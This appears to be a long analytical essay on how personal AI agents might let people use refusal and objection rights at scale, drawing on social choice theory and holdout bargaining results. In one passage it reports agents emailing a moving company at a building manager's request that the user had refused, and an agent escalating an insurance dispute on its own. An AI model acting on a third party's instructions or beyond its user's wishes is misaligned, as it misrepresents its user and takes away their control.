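# AI agents that exercise people's personal rights strategically and at scale

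## Rights of refusal and the agents that now exercise them

Law and custom let people refuse or object to many things that others want to do. A neighbour can object to a building application, and a co-owner can decline to sign the sale of a house. Using these rights has usually taken time and effort, and most people have not used most of them. A personal agent, an AI system that acts for one person in dealings with others, can now do much of this work. It can spot when its user could refuse, write the letter and send it.

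In Britain, for example, councils publish notices of planning applications and invite comments. A resident who wanted to oppose a scheme used to have to see the notice, study the drawings and write in. *Drowning in AI tide*, an article by Peters in the local-government magazine *The MJ*, describes how a resident can instead have AI scan every planning notice within three miles of home and object to each one.

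The council cannot tell from these letters why the resident is objecting. The resident may dislike every one of the schemes, or may be willing to put up with most of them but hope that a developer will offer money or a concession in return for withdrawing the objection. The resident may also have once told an agent to keep an eye on the neighbourhood and have no idea that it has written to anyone. Calculated refusal has been fairly rare until now. The open questions are whether agents would make it common, and which rules could prevent that while preserving the right for people who sincerely object.

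### What a refusal does

A right to object entitles a person to have their opposition received and considered. A right to withhold consent means that something concerning a person, such as an operation or the use of their records, requires their permission. A veto goes further, because one person's refusal decides the matter for everybody. The legal name of a right is a poor guide to its practical effect, which matters more for the question of holdouts.

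Some refusals are separable, meaning that they affect only the refuser's own share. For example, users of Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can opt out of having their conversations train the company's models, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). When one user opts out, Meta can still train on everyone else's conversations. The company loses almost nothing, so the user has little to bargain with.

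The co-owner of a house has a much stronger right of refusal. If the sale needs every owner's signature, an owner with a one per cent share can stop it as surely as an owner with half. The others can ask a court to force a division or a sale, but that takes months and legal fees, so they may well pay the small owner to avoid it. A refusal that stops a decision for everyone is a blocking refusal.

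The planning objection belongs to a third type, the capacity-consuming claim, which is an objection or request that blocks nothing in law but that an office must spend time and money processing. A council may grant permission over any number of objections. Haycock (2026), in *AI In Planning Casework*, observes that a hundred poor arguments are unlikely to carry much weight, whereas a single good point can affect the decision. Somebody still has to read every objection to find the good points. Capacity-consuming claims get their force from delay and expense, which grow with the number of claims. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use the term agentic flooding for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service.

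The boundaries between these types depend on procedure. An opt-out that a clerk has to check by hand is separable but also consumes capacity. An objection that triggers a hearing may delay a building project until its financing lapses, which the developer would find hard to distinguish from a veto.

### Why most rights of refusal go unused

In planning, for example, few people ordinarily use their right to comment. In *Local plans need more and better engagement*, a study for the Royal Town Planning Institute, Gibson counted written responses to consultations on local plans, which guide where building may happen. Responses averaged 0.56% of an authority's population, with a median of 0.33%. The share of people taking part may be lower still, since one person can respond more than once. IHBC's *RTPI finds just 0.56% of people engage with local plan consultations* reports these figures alongside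 polling that found 7% of the public had engaged with the planning system.

Part of the reason is friction, meaning the time, money, knowledge and effort it takes to exercise a right. Schmitz and colleagues use a scheme from public administration research to divide it into learning costs (finding out what one is entitled to and how the rules work), compliance costs (forms, documents, deadlines) and psychological costs (the strain of dealing with an office repeatedly). They match each to something agents can do, from summarising regulations to chasing a reply for weeks. They note that some governments tolerate these burdens, or even keep them on purpose, because they reduce demand. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, calls that arrangement "both unfair and politically convenient" in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*. Loosemore had asked an agent whether the council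 tax band on a house was fair. The agent found that the band was higher than all the neighbours' and proposed next steps. Loosemore stopped it there, but estimated that a finished appeal would take one click and cost about 12p.

Not knowing about a right is a more common reason for not using it. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that American insurers selling plans through the federal marketplace denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and that customers appealed about 263,000 of them, or about three in every thousand. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials on appeal, so about a third of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Customers who lose may be able to go to an independent reviewer, but in KFF's 2023 survey only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to do so, and 51% were unsure.

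People do not always use a right they know about, because saying no to another person is unpleasant. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) asked people who had come to a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them to an experimenter, who would search them in another room. Most members of a separate group, who only imagined the request, thought that a reasonable person would refuse. Of the 103 people who faced the request in the first study, 100 handed over their phones. In a second study the experimenter told people that they could refuse, and compliance did not fall significantly. Sommers and Bohns conclude that the pressure is social and that information does little against it. Their subject was police searches, and a researcher's request in a laboratory differs somewhat from a company's letter, but the studies suggest that reminding people of a right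 will do little to make them use it.

Goodwill is harder to measure. Many people who could object to a neighbour's extension do not mind it, or mind it a little but would rather stay on good terms. IHBC also cites research by the think tank Demos, which found that 63% of the UK population would accept development under certain conditions.

An agent affects some of these causes more than others. It reduces friction directly, and if it monitors entitlements in the background, it reduces ignorance too. It should also weaken social pressure, since the user doesn't have to face the person being refused. Goodwill differs because it restrains a refusal only if someone who feels it makes the decision.

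### Reservation values, holdouts and honest answers

Economists use the term "reservation value" for the lowest payment, or the least favourable terms, that a person would really accept. Suppose a developer needs ten adjoining houses and offers £350,000 for each. If one owner would sell for £300,000 but no less, £300,000 is that owner's reservation value. Reservation values can also be non-monetary. If a resident would accept a new block provided it were one storey lower, that height is the resident's reservation value.

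If this owner says yes to £350,000, or names £300,000 when the developer asks for a minimum, the report is sincere. If the owner says "not under £450,000" in the hope of a better offer, the report is strategic, because the owner chose it for its effect and it does not match what they would accept. A holdout is anyone who withholds an agreement that others need, so an owner who refuses the £350,000 is a holdout whatever the motive. An owner who would have taken the money but refuses in order to get more is a strategic holdout. A neighbour who has lived next door for forty years and would not leave for less than £500,000 is refusing sincerely, because the deal would leave them worse off. The two refusals look the same to an outsider, which causes much of the difficulty in designing rules.

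A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. Suppose the developer makes each owner a single offer, at a price fixed beforehand, and will not make another. An owner who would sell for £300,000 but turns down £350,000 loses £50,000, so owners have no reason to pretend they want more. Ordinary haggling is not strategy-proof, since a convincing show of reluctance can raise the price.

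### What personal agents can do now

By December 2026 the abilities needed for all of this were available to the public. OpenAI's agents, called dots, each work on their own cloud computer, where they browse, draft email, log in to websites with saved passwords and complete purchases. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought some weeks ago now costs $300 less, reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user had not thought of making this small claim against the shop. OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide that month. Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026) reports that OpenAI has more than 100 million paying subscribers, although the company did not say how many are on each plan. Meta writes that Muse,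 which is free for most uses and available so far in the United States, can fill out forms and negotiate for its user, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill.

Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something, and dots ask before important actions. A dot with no assigned task may do research in the background, but in that mode it can only read, and it cannot send messages or operate the browser, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. People also use agents for less than the agents can do. In nearly all the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, people had a language model write the text and then went through the rest of the procedure by hand.

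### Three changes, and which of them is manipulation

With agents like these, more people may use a right they sincerely want to use. People may also start to use their rights strategically, and agents may refuse without any decision by the user. Public discussion of AI-written complaints tends not to distinguish these three cases, although they call for different remedies.

When more people sincerely use their rights, the result can be more just. If, as the insurance figures suggest, a third of appeals succeed and almost nobody appeals, some people are probably going without money that their insurer owes them. (The success rate would likely fall if everyone appealed, since those who appeal now may have better cases.) Someone with a one-in-three chance of winning, whose appeal takes an afternoon worth $60 to them, should file only when more than $180 is at stake. If an agent does the work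 for 20 cents, that threshold falls to 60 cents. A great many valid claims fell below the old threshold and were never made. The English ombudsman for local government, whom Peters quotes, speaks of the "democratisation of complaint-making" but also warns that AI makes many complaints more complex than they need to be.

Extra sincere claims do not mislead anyone about what people want, and if anything they correct the earlier impression that people were content. Officials who weighed objections partly by their number do lose a signal, because they can infer much less about how much a writer cares from a letter that costs 12p than from one that took an evening to write. But the effort also favoured people with free time and confidence with forms, and in the phone experiment social pressure held back nearly everyone. Extra claims may also overwhelm an office, but that is a problem of capacity,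 which more staff or a simpler procedure may solve.

The owner who would sell for £300,000 but holds out for £450,000 misleads the developer about what a deal has to offer, and if enough owners do the same, a project that would have left all of them better off can fail. Agents plausibly make this easier. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect them to lower the cost of searching, communicating and contracting, and an agent instructed to get the best terms can keep up a refusal for months. But no agent can remove the risk that the other side may walk away, in which case the owner loses the £50,000. A resident who objects to a planning application doesn't run this risk, because a failed objection leaves them no worse off. Strategic refusal should therefore spread soonest where people can refuse and later withdraw the refusal at no loss. Courts already face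 something similar with vexatious litigants, who file large numbers of meritless claims, each of them permissible. Schmitz and colleagues point out that transaction costs have so far kept such people rare enough for courts to deal with them case by case.

When an agent refuses on its own initiative, the refusal may not reflect anyone's wishes. The other party assumes it does, but the person may have no view or the opposite one. There is limited evidence that agents overstep in this way. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to email a building manager about a move. The manager replies and asks the assistant to get an insurance certificate from the moving company. The user never asked for that and, when questioned, says no. GLM 5.3 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each emailed the movers in all three runs. Three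 runs are few, and the errand was helpful, but an outsider prompted it, and an outsider who wanted objections on file might try the same approach.

In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li mentions a less clear case from ordinary life. An agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw reportedly escalated a dispute with an insurance company, and the insurer reopened its investigation. The story comes from a company blog, and Li adds that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. The owner may have welcomed the result, but that would make little legal difference because, as Li explains, agents are tools and their acts count as their owners' acts. A resident whose agent filed forty objections could therefore be responsible for all of them without having formed an opinion on any.

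Approval prompts reduce this danger, but how much depends on how people respond to them. In TechRadar's *I tried Meta’s new Muse AI agent*, the reviewer let Muse answer a power company about a visit to check some solar panels. A draft came back within a minute, it looked fine, and the errand was done. A quick look is enough for an appointment, but if a resident gave a batch of drafted objections the same quick look, it would be unclear whether the resident or the agent had refused.

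## How a right over one's own affairs can be manipulated: results from social choice theory

Social choice theory is the branch of economics that studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a decision. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists and philosophers in the field showed how someone can lose a right over a private matter because another person misreports a preference. Their models assume that people tirelessly work out every consequence. Real people rarely do, but a personal AI agent can come much closer.

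### Sen's theorem

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that no procedure for making group decisions can meet three modest demands at once. The procedure must work whatever preferences people have. It must respect the Pareto principle, which means that the group never chooses an outcome if everyone prefers another available one. And it must grant minimal liberty, which means that at least two people are each "decisive" over at least one pair of outcomes. A person is decisive over a pair if the group never chooses the outcome they like less while the other is available. Sen had in mind pairs that differ only in that person's private affairs, such as the colour of their walls.

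Sen's best-known example, which Suzumura (2007) works through in detail in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude may read it, a libertine may read it, or nobody may. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, to educate him. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it. What a man reads is his own business, so each is decisive over whether he reads the book or nobody does.

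The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so his right rules out the outcome in which he reads it. The libertine would rather read it than have nobody read it, so his right rules out the outcome in which nobody does. The Pareto principle rules out the remaining outcome, in which the libertine reads it, because both men would rather the prude read it. No outcome is left because the rankings form a cycle in which nobody reading beats the prude reading, the prude reading beats the libertine reading, and the libertine reading beats nobody reading.

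Neither man has a veto over the other's reading, and each refusal is separable. The clash arises because each man would give up getting his way over his own reading to change what the other reads. Less meddlesome preferences may produce no clash, and the theorem establishes only that some combinations of preferences do. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to the training of AI models on human feedback and concludes that a democratic method will always violate some user's private preferences. The theorem shows only that such a method must fail for some combinations of preferences, and the combination in Mishra's worked example produces no cycle.

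### Gibbard's waiver rule

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a repair, starting from the idea that people may use their rights or bargain them away as they see fit. A sensible person would not use a right if doing so would backfire, so in those cases Gibbard's rule treats the right as waived. Suppose someone has a right to rule out outcome B in favour of outcome A, and prefers A. In Suzumura's formal statement, the rule comes to this:

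1. Start from A, as if the holder had used the right.
2. Find every outcome that can follow from A through a chain of moves. Each move must be one that everybody prefers, or one that somebody other than the holder prefers and has a right to impose.
3. If any of these outcomes, apart from B itself, is no better for the holder than B, the holder loses the right to rule out B. Otherwise the right stands.

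The prude would rather the book went unread than read it himself, so he wants to rule out reading it. But if the book is unread, the libertine has the right to read it. The prude likes that even less than reading it himself, so he loses his right. The libertine wants to rule out the book going unread, which is his worst outcome. He keeps his right because no chain of moves can lead to another outcome as bad for him. The libertine's right then rules out the book going unread, the Pareto principle rules out the libertine reading it, and so the prude reads it. Gibbard proved that the rule always leaves the group at least one option, whatever people's preferences are.

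Suzumura found some of the results hard to accept. In another of Gibbard's examples, two people each choose the colour of their own bedroom walls. One prefers white and the other prefers yellow, regardless of each other's choice, but each cares even more about the other's walls being their favourite colour. Under the waiver rule, both lose the relevant right, and each ends up with the colour they dislike. Both prefer this to each having their own favourite colour, so the Pareto principle is satisfied, but it is odd to describe this as respecting a person's right to choose their own walls.

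A small change to the rule can also make it fail. The economist Jerry Kelly suggested that people should lose a right only if using it could leave them worse off, not if they might only break even. Suzumura proved in 1980 that this apparent improvement brings the impossibility back. In his counterexample, one person wants to match the other, who wants to differ. Under Kelly's version, both keep their rights because they risk only breaking even, and together those rights rule out every outcome.

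The rule is also hard to apply because someone has to know everybody's complete ranking and then trace all the chains. That made it impractical for a street of neighbours. Personal agents could supply the rankings and a computer could trace the chains in a moment, but the result would depend on whatever rankings the agents chose to report.

### Bluffing a neighbour out of a right

Suppose Ben has a tall hedge, and Ana next door is entitled to put up a high fence on her own land. The fence would darken Ben's kitchen, so he ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as the hedge alone, neither, both, and the fence alone. Ana wants more light, so she ranks them as neither, the hedge alone, both, and the fence alone. She doesn't really want to build the fence, because it would cost her £2,000 and shade her own vegetables.

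If both report honestly, Ben keeps his hedge. His right lets him rule out "neither" in favour of "hedge alone". Ana could respond with a fence, but she reports that she doesn't want one, and no other outcome is better for both of them, so Ben's right stands. Both prefer "hedge alone" to the two outcomes with a fence, so it is the only outcome left.

Now suppose Ana falsely reports that she prefers "both" to "hedge alone", meaning that she would build the fence if Ben kept the hedge. She can now move by right from "hedge alone" to "both". Ben likes "both" less than "neither", so the rule takes away his right to keep the hedge. Ana keeps her claimed right to respond to the hedge with a fence, because no chain from "both" leads to an outcome she claims to like less. That rules out "hedge alone". Ben and Ana both prefer "neither" to "both", and both rank "fence alone" last, so only "neither"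 survives and the hedge comes down. The waiver was meant to protect Ben from exercising a right that would leave him worse off, but Ana has used it to remove that right by threatening to build a fence she would never build.

Krüger and Gaertner (1983), in *Alternative Libertarian Claims and Sen's Paradox*, found that other people can remove a right in this way under both Gibbard's original rule and a modified version. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, used an example from Gibbard to prove that the rule is not "cheat-proof", an older term for strategy-proof. The hedge example has the same structure. In Gibbard's example, Edwin wants to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina wants to marry Edwin, and would rather stay single than marry the judge. If she pretends to prefer the judge to staying single, Edwin loses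 his right to refuse her.

Karni adds that Edwin can lie too. In the hedge example, Ben can claim that he would keep the hedge even at the price of the fence, moving "both" above "neither". The four combinations of reports then give these results:

| | Ben reports honestly | Ben exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana reports honestly** | Hedge, no fence | Hedge, no fence |
| **Ana bluffs** | No hedge, no fence | Hedge and fence |

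Honesty on both sides doesn't last, because Ana can gain by bluffing. Ben does best to be honest and lose the hedge if Ana is sure to bluff, and Ana does best to be honest and put up with it if Ben is sure to exaggerate. Each would like the other to give way, but if neither does, they get the result in the table that both like least. Karni concludes that the outcome depends on their personalities, what they know and the rules of the negotiation. How just the outcome is depends on one's view of decisions reached through threats, counter-threats and cheating.

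People often give up such a contest out of fatigue or embarrassment, but an agent told to get the best result doesn't have to. It can also test thousands of rankings to find one that removes a neighbour's right, which few people would do by hand. If only Ana has an agent, she will probably get her way. If both neighbours have one and neither agent backs down, the fence goes up, although neither neighbour wants it.

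Hardly anyone settles disputes by Gibbard's rule itself, but a mediator who asks both neighbours what they would do if the hedge stayed, and then advises Ben to give way, reasons in much the same way and can be fooled by the same bluff.

### Self-supporting preferences

In 1981 Gaertner and Krüger proposed protecting a private choice only where the holder's preference is "self-supporting", which roughly means that the person would keep the preference whatever other people did in their own private affairs. *On the possibility of Paretian liberalism* (2023), a comment on a later, similar proposal, restates the result that this condition is enough to escape Sen's theorem. In a simple version of the test, Ben's preference for the hedge is self-supporting if he ranks every outcome with the hedge above every outcome without it.

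What Ana says about the fence doesn't affect whether Ben passes, so she can't use it to take away his right. Krüger and Gaertner count this in favour of their approach, which they think is closer to the ordinary idea of a right.

At least in its simple version, this protection has a drawback that matters for the problem of strategic holdouts. Ben's honest ranking fails the test because he would rather lose the hedge than have both hedge and fence, so he has no protected right even against an honest neighbour. If he exaggerates, as in the right-hand column of the table, he passes. The test stops other people from taking away a right by lying, but it gives the holder a reason to lie to keep it, and an agent working for Ben would soon discover this.

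Sen preferred to leave rights alone and weaken the Pareto principle, an idea Suzumura developed. A "liberal" in their sense asks the group to ignore any of his preferences that conflict with what other people want in their own protected affairs. If the prude is a liberal, he stops pressing his wish that the libertine should not read the book. The two men's preferences then no longer count as unanimous, and the libertine gets the book. In general, the solution works if at least one person is a liberal. But it depends on that person voluntarily holding back a preference that could have helped them, and an agent built to press every advantage would not do that unless its user told it to.

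### Trading the use of rights

Harel and Nitzan proposed in 1987 that people should be able to swap rights. If the prude and the libertine both prefer the prude reading the book to the libertine reading it, they could swap, so that the prude decides whether the libertine reads it and the libertine decides whether the prude does. The prude then rules out the libertine reading it, the libertine rules out the book going unread, and the prude reads it.

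Suzumura objects that the scheme is paternalistic and hardly liberal, because each man now runs part of the other's private life according to his own tastes. He also shows that the scheme, as Harel and Nitzan define it, allows exchanges that create a cycle of conflicting rights where none existed.

People could instead keep their rights and agree on how to use them. Suppose each man has his own copy. Regardless of what the other does, the prude prefers not to read his copy and the libertine prefers to read his. Without an agreement, the libertine reads and the prude does not, although both would prefer that the prude read and the libertine did not. A promise to swap would help them both, but each would gain by breaking it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two people whose separate best choices leave both worse off.

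In his 1980 paper, Suzumura asked what would change if each person could choose a policy that depends on the other's choice and could predict the other's policy. The swap then becomes a stable outcome, but the original result is stable too, so prediction alone doesn't guarantee that the two will reach the better outcome. If one person wants to match and the other wants to differ, no outcome is stable.

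Agents might make such bargains easier, because they can write down conditional promises and check whether the other side has kept them. They would also give people a reason to claim rights they don't want to use. If Ben doesn't care about his hedge but Ana will pay to have it removed, he can sell his right to keep it, and an agent seeking income would look for such rights. One response is to ban the sale of objections.

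### Rights as permitted actions

Sen and Gibbard both treated a right as a weight that the group must give to somebody's preference. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people who have a right to live in Massachusetts or New York simply choose one, and the group then decides whatever is still open. Gärdenfors and Sugden turned this idea into formal models in the 1980s, and Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura developed it further in 1992. Their models describe rights with a game form, which lists the people involved, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. Ben's right to his hedge is his freedom to keep it or cut it down, together with other people's duty not to cut it down or punish him for his choice.

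An example about shirts shows how Sen's account of rights differs from the game-form account. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first wants their shirts to match, the second wants them to differ, and neither knows what the other will wear. Each cautiously picks the shirt whose worst result is less bad. With the rankings that Gaertner et al. assume, the first wears blue and the second wears white. The first would have preferred both to wear white, so on Sen's account the group has violated the first person's right, even though both wore the shirt they chose. If both people have full rights of Sen's kind, all four combinations violate someone's right, while none does on the game-form account.

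In the example with two copies of the novel, each man chooses only what he himself reads, yet they end up with a result that both like less than another they could have had. This counts against the conclusion of some philosophers that the paradox was never real. *Rights and Social Choice*, a 1987 essay, argues for example that Sen's theorem reveals no conflict between rights and the Pareto principle, and that some of the related results depend on an unacceptable account of what rights are.

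Treating rights as actions does remove the trick with the hedge. Whatever ranking Ana reports, the hedge stays until Ben cuts it down. If Ben knows she doesn't really want a fence, he can ignore the threat. When a person's best choice is the same whatever others do, as with the two readers, they gain nothing from calculation, so even a tireless agent will do what its user would have done.

Threats do not disappear, however. Ben may not know what Ana wants, and such private information matters a great deal when people bargain over payments. Ana could also make her threat credible by instructing an agent to order the fence if the hedge is still standing on 1 June, and giving up the power to cancel the order. Ben could then no longer count on her backing down, even though she would regret the fence if it were built.

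Exercising a right many times raises a separate problem. If a game form allows a resident one objection to each planning application, it also allows the resident to object to forty applications. Nobody needed to decide whether that was acceptable when each objection took an evening to write. Sen made a related point in a 1992 reply, arguing that the merit of a list of permitted actions depends on the reasons for permitting them, and that those reasons have to take account of how the actions affect other people. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) starts from this point and gives the example of a smoker and a non-smoker who share a public space. Letting each act freely doesn't settle whether the smoker may light up, because society must first decide whose claim takes priority.

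Sen pointed out that people have rights over matters they cannot control themselves, such as a Hindu's right to be cremated according to Hindu rites. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura accommodate such rights in the game-form account by letting someone else act for the holder, provided they do what the holder would have chosen. By that standard, a personal agent exercises its user's right only when it refuses something the user would have refused. If an agent objects to forty planning applications for a resident who would have objected to two of them, only those two objections exercise the resident's right.

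## Why bargaining breaks down when many people each hold a veto

A person who holds a right to refuse can often sell it. If Ana would pay more to have Ben's hedge removed than Ben would need to give it up, both can gain from a deal. Personal agents make this kind of bargaining much easier, which may well turn most refusals between two neighbours into deals. Some people hope the same will happen more widely, but when a deal needs the consent of a hundred people, the main obstacle is that nobody knows what the others would really accept, and faster negotiation doesn't remove that obstacle.

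### The hopeful case

The economist Ronald Coase set out the underlying argument in 1960. Suppose smoke from a factory costs the laundry next door £1,000 a year, and a filter would cost £600. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter. If the factory has a right to smoke, the laundry can pay for the filter and still save £400. The filter goes in either way, as long as the two can make a deal cheaply. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other party, haggling and enforcing the deal. When the smoke drifts over ten thousand homes, these costs can use up the whole gain from a deal, and governments usually write a rule instead.

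Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could remove most of this barrier. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel lorries to enter the street, and a delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of another route. When a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, all the agents drop their prices to clear the way. A price lets through journeys that are worth more to the driver than the harm they do to residents, while a flat ban stops essential and trivial journeys alike. Krier thinks that negotiations that cost $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies.

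Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could lead to more bargaining as well as make it cheaper. Standard models assume that people want to settle quickly because their time is scarce. An agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can open talks earlier, run many at once and keep them going longer. Agents could also make some complex allocation rules practical. Some matching rules require everyone to rank hundreds of options, which few people will do, but an agent could work out a ranking from a few paragraphs about its user's tastes.

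The same authors warn about congestion. If AI lets people tailor job applications with almost no effort, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to pick out good candidates. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market in which customers' agents contact tradespeople. When every customer had an agent, requests rose fivefold, the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and the net benefit to everyone fell by 88%. The market collapsed because of a familiar problem, which is that each agent ignored the burden its messages placed on everyone else. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss. The customers and their tastes were invented, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real market.

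Krier also sees a danger that prices alone do not remove. A resident might block a deal by demanding an absurd sum, and agents could produce "digital NIMBYism", organised opposition to anything built nearby, on an unprecedented scale. Krier treats these as design problems and suggests remedies, including a bargaining club that makes one joint offer and a fee on high asking prices. The difficulty depends on the kind of deal. The lorry can take another street if a resident asks too much, but in another of Krier's examples, a developer has to find a price that every homeowner would accept.

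### Ten farmers and an airfield

*Concordance among Holdouts* (Kominers and Weyl, 2010) illustrates the difficulty with ten farmers. Each farm is worth a whole number from 1 to 10 to its owner, with every number equally likely, and only the owner knows which it is. A buyer needs all ten farms for an airfield worth 90. The farms are worth 55 in total to their owners on average, so the airfield would create an average gain of 35. The chance that they are worth more than 90 in total is about one in 108,000, so the airfield should almost certainly go ahead.

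Suppose the buyer makes each farmer one final offer. Offers of 9 would use up the airfield's entire value of 90. Each farmer accepts unless the farm is worth 10, which gives a 0.9 probability that any one accepts and a 0.9^10 probability, or about 35%, that all ten do. Offers of 8 would leave the buyer a profit of 10 but would succeed only 11% of the time. To be certain of getting all ten farms, the buyer would have to pay 10 for each, or 100 in total, which is more than the airfield is worth.

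With a hundred farmers and an airfield worth 900, the airfield is still worth 9 per farm, and the project is even more certain to be worthwhile because the farmers' high and low values average out. But if each farmer is offered 9, all hundred accept only about once in 38,000 attempts.

The farmers who turn down 9 in these calculations are refusing sincerely. Refusal can become strategic if the buyer instead asks the farmers to name their own prices and pays whatever they ask, as long as the total is no more than 90. A farmer whose farm is worth 5 could ask for 25, and if the other nine are honest, the deal still goes through about 97% of the time. In the version with a hundred farms, the same farmer could ask for 250 and the deal would almost always go through. But every farmer can reason like this, and if all ten ask for 25, the total is 250 and nobody sells. Kominers and Weyl trace the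 idea to the French economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot, who argued in 1838 that a product costs more when separate owners control its parts than when one owner controls them all.

Agents could deliver the offers and collect the replies in a second, but these figures would stay the same because none of them includes a cost of negotiating.

### Why no cleverer procedure helps

Instead of making a single offer, the buyer might hold several rounds of talks or offer payments that depend on what the other farmers say. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that no such procedure solves the problem in a large group. Their theorem concerns a yes-or-no decision on which everyone must agree. It assumes that each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them, that one person's value gives no clue to anybody else's, and that no outsider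 subsidises the deal. Under these and some mild technical assumptions, the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everybody knows that the project is worthwhile.

The airfield shows why. Take any procedure, and write q(v) for the probability that the airfield goes ahead when a particular farmer reports the value v, and x(v) for that farmer's average payment. Two conditions have to hold:

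- A farmer whose farm is worth 10 must not lose by taking part, so x(10) must be at least 10 × q(10).
- A farmer whose farm is worth only v must not gain by claiming that it is worth 10, so x(v) − v × q(v) must be at least x(10) − v × q(10).

Together they imply that x(v) must be at least v × q(v) + (10 − v) × q(10). In a small group, a claim of 10 might noticeably reduce the chance of a deal, which discourages exaggeration. In a group of thousands, one farmer's claim hardly changes that chance, so q(v) and q(10) are nearly the same number, q. Every farmer must therefore be paid at least about 10 × q, including those who would sell for 1. The airfield brings in only 9 × q per farm, so it can cover the payments only if q is close to zero, meaning the airfield almost never goes ahead.

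The argument covers haggling as well as formal procedures. Suppose each farmer tells a personal agent the farm's true value, and the agents then negotiate for a month. If each agent plays its user's best strategy, no farmer gains by lying to the agent. The whole negotiation is therefore equivalent to a single procedure in which everyone reports honestly, which economists call the revelation principle. So the two conditions apply to it, however skilled the agents are and however long they negotiate.

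The theorem has a practical limit. If the airfield were worth 11 per farm, the buyer could pay everyone 10 and they would all agree. Unanimity therefore works when a project brings in enough to pay every person what the most reluctant one might need. It breaks down when the project is worthwhile but the gain per person is small compared with the differences in what people might want.

Neighbours' values are rarely independent, since a road that bothers one house will probably bother the next. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, proved a similar result for groups in which people's values may resemble their neighbours' but reveal almost nothing about the group as a whole. The theorem requires some further technical conditions and covers only "anonymous" procedures, in which the decision depends on what people report and not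 on who reports it. As the group grows, the decision and the payments stop responding to what people say. If everybody may refuse, things stay as they are. In one example, the upper limit on the probability of change is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of people, so quadrupling the group halves the limit.

Lehrer and Neeman deliberately leave out strategic holdouts. People in their model veto only what would leave them worse off, and bargaining still fails because the group cannot afford to find out who would be worse off and what they would need. Their example is American oil fields, where owners broadly agreed that running each field as a single operation was efficient. In 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully unified. Other causes may have contributed, but the owners' disagreement over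 who should get what fits the theory.

These results reverse part of Coase's argument. The filter was installed no matter who held the right, but in a large group the starting rights may decide the outcome. If every resident can veto a building, it stays unbuilt even when it is worth more than all their losses. If the developer may build freely and the residents have to pay to stop it, each resident is tempted to understate the harm and let the others pay, so the building goes up even when the losses are larger. Krier calls the choice of starting rights constitutional because it affects who ends up richer, and in a large group it may also determine what gets built.

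Two people bargaining alone fare much better, though not perfectly. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied one buyer and one seller who each know only what the item is worth to themselves. When it is uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile sale. Suppose each person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's. Nearly half of the worthwhile sales fail, but those sales would have produced the smallest gains, so the pair lose only about a sixth of the total benefit.

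Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that two parties can avoid even this loss if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. Myerson and Satterthwaite had assumed that an extra pound is worth the same to a person however much money they have. Garratt and Pycia's result probably doesn't extend to large groups, since Lehrer and Neeman's theorem allows for people who dislike risk.

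### From rare refusals to common ones

Large groups do sometimes reach unanimous deals, partly because many people who could refuse never get round to it. A simple model shows how quickly that could change.

Suppose that people refuse a deal, just as they would file an insurance appeal, only when the expected gain (allowing for the risk that the deal falls through) exceeds the cost. Most people would gain little from refusing, and a few would gain a lot. In an invented example, the average gain is £20, and the share of people who would gain more than £c is e^(−c/20). If refusing costs £140 in time and trouble, about 0.1% of people refuse. The share rises to 1% at £92 and 5% at £60.

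If a deal needs n consents and each person refuses with probability p, independently of the others, everyone consents with probability (1 − p)^n:

| Share who refuse (p) | 10 consents needed | 100 consents needed | 1,000 consents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
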